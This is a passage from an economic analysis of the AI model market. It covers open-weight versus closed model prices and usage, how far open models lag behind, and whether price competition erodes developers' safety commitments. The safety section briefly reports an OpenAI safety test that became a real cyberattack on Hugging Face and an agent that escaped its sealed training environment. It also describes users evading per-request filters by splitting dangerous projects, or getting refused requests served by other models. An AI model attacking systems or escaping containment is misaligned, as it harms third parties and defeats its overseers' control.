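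The benchmarks may also miss real differences in ability. Demirer and colleagues found that different models led in different kinds of work, and that use was more concentrated within most categories than on the platform as a whole, as one would expect if models have specialties. Customers also wanted different amounts of ability for different tasks. On Artificial Analysis's index, where the best model scored above 0.7, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 and those used for translation averaged 0.32.

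The same paper has the best data on multi-homing, or using several suppliers of the same service at once. Microsoft gave the researchers records of individual firms' Azure use between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%. Most of these firms put more than 90% of their use on one model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation, but a substantial minority put at least 15% of their use on a second model.

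The Azure data counted a firm as multi-homing if it used more than one model, even if they were all versions of GPT. A firm that bought GPT from Microsoft and Claude from Amazon did not count as multi-homing, because Azure did not sell Claude at the time. Demirer and colleagues published a version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract repeats the 90% price difference but mentions only OpenRouter data and omits multi-homing, so the Azure result still depends on the working paper.

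### 78% of the tokens, a quarter of the money

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of that period to 78% in the week of November 23, though closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money.

These shares imply that the average closed-model token cost about ten times as much as the average open-weight one. If customers spent $100 on 100 tokens, $74 would buy 22 closed-model tokens at $3.36 each, and $26 would buy 78 open-weight tokens at 33 cents each.

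The ratio is approximate. With open-weight models' 73% share of tokens from two weeks earlier, it would be a little under eight to one. Free tokens could also distort it, because some hosts give limited free access to certain models, and free tokens add to a model's share of use but not to its share of spending. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the open-weight tokens were free, the ratio among paid tokens would be about eight to one. Free trials of closed models would have the opposite effect.

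The ratio also reflects what customers chose to buy, which may be cheap models for easy work and expensive models for hard work, so it doesn't show that anyone could replace a given closed model at a tenth of the price. Open-weight prices can also rise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on August 16, the first list-price increase the report records for an open model.

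Open-weight models' share of spending has risen from about 4% in mid-2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimate, to more than a quarter now, although OpenRouter emphasizes that they have not overtaken closed models in spending as they have in tokens. The two studies measure spending differently, but probably not differently enough to explain a sixfold increase.

Closed models lost share on OpenRouter, but customers' total spending there grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. If closed models still had 96% of that spending in January, their revenue on the platform grew about 6.5-fold. People can cite the falling share as evidence that developers will lose their leverage, or the rising revenue as evidence that they will keep it.

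### Agents and the 84% fall in price

Most of the new tokens came from agents. OpenRouter classifies API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, by usage patterns such as how often tools are called and how quickly one request follows another. Keys with agent-like usage accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025. In November 2026 they accounted for 79% of tokens, but only 21% of requests and 54% of spending.

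Agents use so many tokens because they keep rereading their own work. In October, the average agent request had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request, and 99% of the tokens in agents' traffic were input. Agent keys averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for human keys.

This makes the average price per token hard to interpret. On OpenRouter, a new input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent and a person use the same model. If 90% of the agent's input is cached, and the person sends 2,500 new tokens and gets 1,000 back, the agent's tokens cost about 86% less on average. A customer who replaced a chatbot with an agent would therefore pay less per token even if no seller cut its prices.

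OpenRouter's average price fell 84% between early January and late November. The growth of agents can't explain this drop alone, because in January agent use cost more per token than human use.

| Average price per million tokens | Week of January 5 | Week of November 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keys | $1.00 | $0.12 | −88% |
| Human keys | $0.82 | $0.41 | −50% |

At January's prices, a larger share of usage from agents would have slightly raised the average price per token. OpenRouter's explanation is that agents had to use expensive models in January and February because only a few developers' models could do this work well, and that open-weight models then became good enough. Hosts also worked on caching more of what agents reread, and some developers cut their prices. All of these changes would lower the price per token for agent work, but only the switch to open-weight models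 is direct evidence that customers found a substitute.

A lower price per token can still come with a larger bill. At November's average prices, an agent's 86,200 tokens cost about one cent, about seven times as much as a person's 3,500 tokens. Spending has grown more slowly than token use since early October. OpenRouter suggests this may be because businesses are managing AI costs more carefully.

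### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter is a small part of the market by spending. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue reached $140 million in July. Its fee is about 5% of what customers spend, which would put their spending at a little under $3 billion a year. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter.

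Much open-weight use also bypasses OpenRouter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, when OpenRouter was processing a little over ten trillion. Open-weight models that companies run on their own machines don't appear in anyone's figures. But OpenRouter's data also leaves out large companies that buy closed models directly, and its customers are disproportionately young software companies that chose a marketplace to try many models. Nagle and Yue think that, on balance, OpenRouter's data probably makes open-weight models look more popular than they are.

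The figures for Vercel's aggregator moved in the same direction a few months later. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 11% of its tokens in April and 29% in June, but less than 4% of June's spending. These figures imply that closed models cost about ten times as much per token, a ratio much like OpenRouter's. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that in August the open-weight share of tokens reached 56% and the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

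Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. A few heavy users could account for much of this increase, since Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June. Customers also kept paying for Claude. In July, Anthropic had 30% of Vercel's tokens and 65% of the spending, and Vercel calculates that Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's on average.

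There is less data on direct sales to large companies, and most of it describes closed models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed chief information officers for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Of their companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter. The survey refers to 2026 as a future year, so it predates the surge in open-weight use.

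The survey supplies evidence missing from the Azure data. At least 22% of these companies must have used both developers' models in production, since 78% and 44% add up to 122%. Many large companies were therefore buying from rival frontier developers before open-weight models became popular.

The more recent evidence on companies that buy directly from developers is indirect. Ramp's data on business payments, described earlier, showed customers moving to cheaper models, but often to ones from the same developers. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while open-weight models took over most of the traffic on both aggregators. Anthropic probably could not have grown this much if large companies had been replacing Claude with open-weight models as fast as the aggregators' token shares suggest. The aggregators' data therefore probably overstate how far the whole market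 has moved, although they may also show where it is heading.

A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When Mozilla asked about problems with open models, 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure, 26% security or compliance and 24% maintenance, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla promotes open software, but the answers fit Taboga's argument that customers are buying a whole service. They also suggest that hosting companies could erode part of the premium for closed models by taking over most of the infrastructure and maintenance work for open ones, without improving the models themselves.

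### What customers switch to

Market shares don't show where customers go when a price rises. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) tries to estimate this using 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, from late August 2025 to late February 2026.

The price of a given model hardly ever changes, which was the main obstacle to estimating how customers respond to prices. Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or another's cheap ones, and used the average price customers paid for each product. He then fitted a nested logit, a standard economic model of demand that allows customers to switch more easily among open products or among closed products than between the two. He estimated σ, the parameter that measures how much this division matters, at 0.78. A value of 0 would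 mean that the division doesn't matter, and a value close to 1 would mean that nearly all competition takes place within each category.

If the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group would rise by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group would rise by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within the groups than between them (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 49).

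This is some of the best evidence against treating all models as one commodity, but it has weaknesses. The average price of a group can fall because customers move to a cheaper model inside it, with no change in any list price. Lisk corrects for this with variables such as the number of competing products, but the correction works only if those variables affect demand solely through prices and market shares. He also chose the open–closed split in advance. Since most open-weight models are cheap, the split may partly reflect the difference between cheap and expensive models.

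His estimate of how many customers a seller loses by raising its price is less reliable. He calculates that a 10% price increase would reduce a product's use by about 8%, or by 11% under a different assumption about the size of the market. By the Lerner rule from earlier, a seller that loses 0.78% of its sales for each 1% price increase should have a margin of 128%, which is impossible. Either sellers were charging less than they could to win customers, or the estimate is too low.

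Lisk's data also end just before agents moved to open-weight models in large numbers, so the two groups may be more interchangeable now. OpenRouter's totals provide a partial check. Between the first week of December 2025 and the last full week of November 2026, weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. Open-weight models went from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion, and closed models from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. Use of closed models therefore grew nearly fifteenfold, even as their share fell from about 69% to 22%, so open-weight models must have gained mainly by taking on new work. Some of that work would have gone to closed models if the open ones hadn't been good enough, but much of it might not have been worth doing at ten times the price.

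Case studies of new releases support this. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, measured in tokens, and had little effect on usage of OpenAI's and Google's models. These customers seem to have seen few substitutes for Claude other than another Claude model.

Using many models has become normal for big users. On Vercel's aggregator in May 2026, most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more models, while most of the smallest ones used only one. High-volume workloads used more than 30 on average, according to Vercel. This is far from the Azure pattern of 2025, although a firm can use 30 models and still give one of them 90% of its work. Using many models gives a customer bargaining power, because it has already built and tested the connections it would need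 to switch. But it isn't evidence that the models are interchangeable, since a customer whose models were all equally good at everything would need only the cheapest one and a backup.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The substitutes available to a customer depend on how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag in days, using an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score.

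On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level closed models had reached 177 days earlier. The leader overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so there is no steady trend across these models.

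Other measures give a longer lag. Mozilla used data from the testing group METR, which rates a model by how long a person would need for the tasks the model can complete half of the time. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models' cybersecurity skills for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported the result in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

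| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's progress index | December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. Mozilla calculates that a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The best closed model in its comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, had a limit of about 12 hours, which would put the open-weight limit at around 7. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks shorter than eight hours and neither can do tasks longer than twelve. This is an oversimplification, because both limits are task lengths at which a model fails half the time, and someone with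 a four-hour task may still pay for the more reliable model. But the calculation gives a reasonable explanation of why closed models command a premium for tasks just within reach of the best models. Those tasks get longer as the models improve.

The lag also varies by subject. By September, Kimi K3 had taken first place in a website coding test judged by developers in blind votes, and it had nearly tied GPT-5.6 Sol on an older version of Terminal-Bench. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The difference was larger in a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A firm that builds websites and one that reviews long contracts could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether models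 are interchangeable.

### What could narrow or widen the gap

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between frontier developers and others widens and narrows in cycles. A frontier developer pulls ahead by finding a new way to make models more useful, such as training them to reason or to act as agents, and others then work out what it did and catch up. They tested models from three such eras on benchmarks from each era, and found that the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Nagle and Yue found that catching up also got faster on GPQA, with the average time falling from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

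Nagle and Yue attribute the speed at which open models have recently been catching up to rising investment by Chinese developers and Meta's continued releases of its Llama models. Cloutier and colleagues attribute it to competitors' ability to learn from the leaders, and think distillation makes it especially hard to keep an advance secret. If frontier developers got better at preventing distillation, open-weight developers would have to rediscover more for themselves.

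Simple extrapolations of the open models' lag have a poor record. In June, Dborin extrapolated the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. Dborin himself didn't trust the extrapolation. The average lag over his 18 benchmarks had stayed flat, and he noted that much of the models' overall improvement had come in coding. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be a similar mistake. The length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the open ones would catch up in about 11 months if both trends held, but a new kind of training at one frontier developer would be enough to break them.

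The gap could also widen without any breakthrough if developers keep their best models private. Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Only public models matter to a customer choosing today, but a developer with a large private lead can release a better model whenever an open-weight one gets close.

Access to computing power is another constraint, particularly for Chinese developers, which built seven of the eight open-weight models among OpenRouter's ten most used in August. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule can't undo the release of existing weights, and hosts outside China can keep selling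 those models, but it could delay new ones. If nobody released a better open-weight model for a year after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would grow from 64 days to 429.

That is unlikely, because American developers also publish weights and the rule doesn't restrict their use of chips. If the Chinese developers did fall behind, Ergo's lag of about six months roughly indicates how far the remaining open-weight models would trail the frontier. The difference between three months and six could be worth a lot to a developer like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. Some of those models already have a cheap open-weight rival with a similar score when the lag is three months, but hardly any would if it were six.

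## Whether price competition erodes developers' safety commitments

A safety commitment is a developer's published promise to test, safeguard, delay or withhold models under stated conditions. Keeping it takes money and time, and a frontier developer may have little of either to spare when an open-weight rival is about three months behind.

### Money, time and rivals' behavior

Thinner margins could leave less money for safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the computing needed to monitor its models during training and testing at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. At that rate, monitoring all customer requests would cost Anthropic about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, since it spent about 15 cents of each dollar on serving customers in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's reported gross margin of 33% in 2025 implies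 costs of 67 cents per dollar. If all of that went on running models, monitoring would cost OpenAI about 13 cents per dollar, a large expense in a price war.

Delaying a release also costs a developer more when it depends on its newest model, as Anthropic does. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns $100 million a month from its current model and would earn $300 million from the next one. Holding the new model back for a month costs $200 million. If cheap models cut the old model's earnings to $20 million, the same delay costs $280 million. But if cheap models also catch up with the new model and cut its earnings to $100 million, the delay costs only $80 million.

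A developer is therefore under the most pressure not to delay a release when cheap models have matched its last model but not its next one. With open-weight models three months behind and a new frontier model every six months, a developer is in roughly that position whenever it has a model ready to release.

Some commitments also explicitly allow a developer to loosen them if a rival is less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm: if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune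 (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still applying it in September, when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities.

A rival's low price can't trigger this clause, but a dangerous open-weight model could, if OpenAI counted its maker as a frontier developer. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, so such a release would more likely affect safeguards on OpenAI's older capabilities than on its newest.

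Anthropic's conditional promises are in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
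| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other three, and it describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. Makers of open-weight models also have a lot of influence because of the word "all" in the second row. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so the developer would struggle to argue that it had contained the risk of misuse. One open-weight model close to the "highly capable" threshold could therefore release Anthropic from both promises to delay, whatever the model cost to use. If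 Anthropic went ahead partly because competitors' models were just as risky, it would still have to publish its comparison with them and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

### A simple model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

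A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to

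*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

As a made-up example, suppose full precautions would slow a team by 12 months and *e* is 0.5. A leader six months ahead takes every precaution. A leader three months ahead takes half of them, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a one-month lead, the chance is 83%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

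In the version with known capabilities, the leader only has to worry about its closest rival, because a team further back would have to take even bigger risks to win. An open-weight developer three months behind doesn't affect the leader's choice if another frontier developer is one month behind. If the frontier rivals slow down or drop out, the open-weight developer becomes the closest rival and does affect that choice.

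The model doesn't include prices, and it assumes a single race with one decisive winner, whereas developers release a succession of AI models and several make money. Price competition could still affect *e*. A developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud providers may not survive losing its lead, so it has a lot to lose if a rival wins. If competition had already removed most of the profit from being first, the developer would have less reason to take risks to get there first.

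### Reasons to expect the opposite

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which it would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety. This has worked to some extent. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters against requests for help with biological weapons.

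Customers pay for reliability, and some safety work provides it. A company that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions and not deceive anyone. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition for customers therefore probably supports safety work that improves reliability much more than work that prevents catastrophes.

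Large margins can also pay for a faster race. Anthropic already spends far more on computing for research and training than on serving customers. According to Mowshowitz, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A price war could slow the race by reducing such sums, but only if investors stopped making up the difference. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) relays reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but it kept developing new models.

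A developer with less market power may also do less damage if it breaks its promises. If a company with 60% of all users drops a safeguard, it exposes six times as many people as a company with 10% would. Market share therefore matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but much less for catastrophes that a single accident could cause. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%, regardless of their market shares.

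### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment with the conditional promises above. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

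Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited, for example, a RAND report that described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

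Anthropic put more weight on competition in the policy itself. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

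None of these explanations mentions cheap models or falling prices. That omission alone is weak evidence against price pressure, because a company might prefer not to admit to commercial pressure. But the timing also suggests that prices were not the cause. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, and the large price cuts on frontier developers' models came months later. Anthropic also reported that its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had come at "reasonable costs". It still planned to maintain those safeguards whatever others did, but it gave up the promise to stop. This suggests that it feared falling behind more than the expense. The competitors most able to overtake it were other frontier developers, though its wording does not exclude makers of open-weight models.

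Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That leaves Anthropic to decide at a time when pausing would be expensive, which an advance commitment was supposed to prevent.

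### What Anthropic told investors

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic filed its prospectus six weeks later, and Mowshowitz reads it as committing the company to bring in outside evaluators on its own, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is consistent with this reading. In it, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power, and wrote that it would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated.

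In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also centers its business plan on AI that helps build its successors, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. That pressure comes from other frontier developers. A maker of cheap models that follows three months behind may take Anthropic's easier work, but it would not build such AI before Anthropic unless it overtook the frontier.

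A prospectus has to warn investors about whatever could hurt the business, so it tends to describe competition pessimistically. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus was pessimistic about safety too, warning that the insurance industry as a whole may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic could not insure itself, it would have a financial reason to be careful, although a catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company could pay for.

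Nolan's account also includes a commitment that Anthropic kept at some cost. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, the month Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The prospectus warns that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or look elsewhere. Anthropic may have kept this commitment and dropped the other because it can lose some sales and still train its next model, while a pause would risk letting competitors get ahead.

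### Fable's data-retention rule

Anthropic's requirement that it keep Fable 5 customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days tested whether a developer could impose a safeguard that customers disliked. The rule had a plausible safety purpose, since a filter that checks each request separately can miss someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions. With stored records, Anthropic can look for patterns across days of use, and when it discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can check who has already used that method. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic listed this kind of later monitoring as a separate layer of defense after real-time filters. In April 2026, two months before the rule took effect, it reported finishing an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

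The same records could help Anthropic catch competitors who copy its models through distillation, so the rule may also have protected its business. OpenAI has previewed a system that looks for misuse across requests without keeping customers' data, so 30 days of storage may not be the only way to get the safety benefit.

The rule probably cost Anthropic some sales in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz suggests, but nobody has published an estimate. A 1% loss of that quarter's revenue would have been $170 million, compared with the $600 million that Anthropic attributed to price cuts and discounts.

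OpenAI was probably the bigger source of pressure, because customers could buy a frontier model there without the retention rule. Open-weight models offered more privacy, since a company can run one on its own machines without sending data to anyone, but they were weaker. In both cases, the attraction was privacy, not price. Anthropic eventually compromised by letting customers hold the records themselves while it kept the automated monitoring. Competition may have forced Anthropic to make the safeguard less intrusive, but it didn't make the company abandon it.

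### OpenAI paused during a price war

On August 18, 2026, less than three weeks after it cut Luna's price, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research had caused "great cost and delays". At the time, according to Liu, investors were unhappy that OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

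This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a developer under commercial pressure won't slow down. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to pause. In July, one of its safety tests had turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The pause also lasted only two weeks, about 15% of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for open-weight models. Liu notes that some commenters suspected the pause was marketing or a cover for disappointing training runs, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether it was.

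Other evidence from the same summer is less reassuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped its sealed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI now cites that disadvantage to argue for shared rules, so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

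### Joint limits

If every frontier developer slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people's abilities. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest a penalty for violations.

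OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. In general, perplexity is *e* (now the mathematical constant, about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, sharing that information without an agreement would make the race more dangerous, but developers can't agree on a limit without some shared measure.

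Anthropic replied to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write code and solve problems. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without breaking the rules.

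The companies may face legal trouble even before they agree on anything. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

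Customers have some reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown. No member would have to worry about another member's better model, so all of them could keep charging high prices for their existing models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and making a profit when Amodei proposed slowing it. Under the race model, a more charitable explanation is that a leader has more room for caution than its rivals. The facts fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

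### If makers of open models stay outside

If frontier developers agreed to stop at today's level of capability and open-weight models kept improving at their recent pace, the open-weight models would reach that level in about three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. After that, the limit would hold back only the companies that had agreed to it.

The delay could be longer, because open-weight developers learn partly from frontier models and would probably slow down once they had nothing new to copy. Some Chinese developers may also have trouble getting enough chips. Even a few months could be useful to the members, who could, for example, fix software flaws that their models had found and open-weight models could not yet find.

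In the race model, an agreement would leave its members racing an open-weight rival that is months behind, instead of a frontier rival that may be only weeks behind. The members could then take more precautions without losing the lead, but only about as many as the months-long gap allowed.

The agreement would also come under commercial pressure as the gap closed. Once an open-weight model matched the members' best models, the members would lose much of their price premium, giving each a strong reason to release something better. Cheap models may therefore do little to weaken safety commitments while frontier developers are racing, but they may weaken them much more if those developers ever agree to stop racing.

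## Whether one developer's safeguards matter when requests can go elsewhere

Suppose a frontier developer resists these pressures and keeps all its safety commitments. When its model refuses a dangerous request, the person who sent it can still try another model. Displacement is the share of refused or restricted users who get equivalent help from another model, so

harm prevented = harmful requests refused × (1 − displacement)

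If a developer refuses 1,000 harmful requests and displacement is 70%, it prevents 300.

Displacement depends on how many people try another model after a refusal and how many of those get equally good help. If 80% try again and 90% of them succeed, displacement is 72%. Routers mainly raise the share who try again, because signing up with a second developer takes some effort, while a router's customer only has to pick another model from a list. A router that automatically retried refused requests on other models would push that share close to 100%.

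The formula counts all requests equally, so it probably overstates how well safeguards work. People with a serious plan are more likely to keep looking after a refusal than people who ask on a whim.

Displacement also depends on what other developers do. Suppose developers A and B have equally good models, and each gets 1,000 harmful requests. If only A refuses them and 70% of the people it refuses get help from B, A's refusals prevent 300 requests from being fulfilled. If B starts refusing too, and open-weight models can help only 10% of the people refused, the total rises to 1,800. B's safeguard adds 1,500, more than the 1,000 harmful requests B received.

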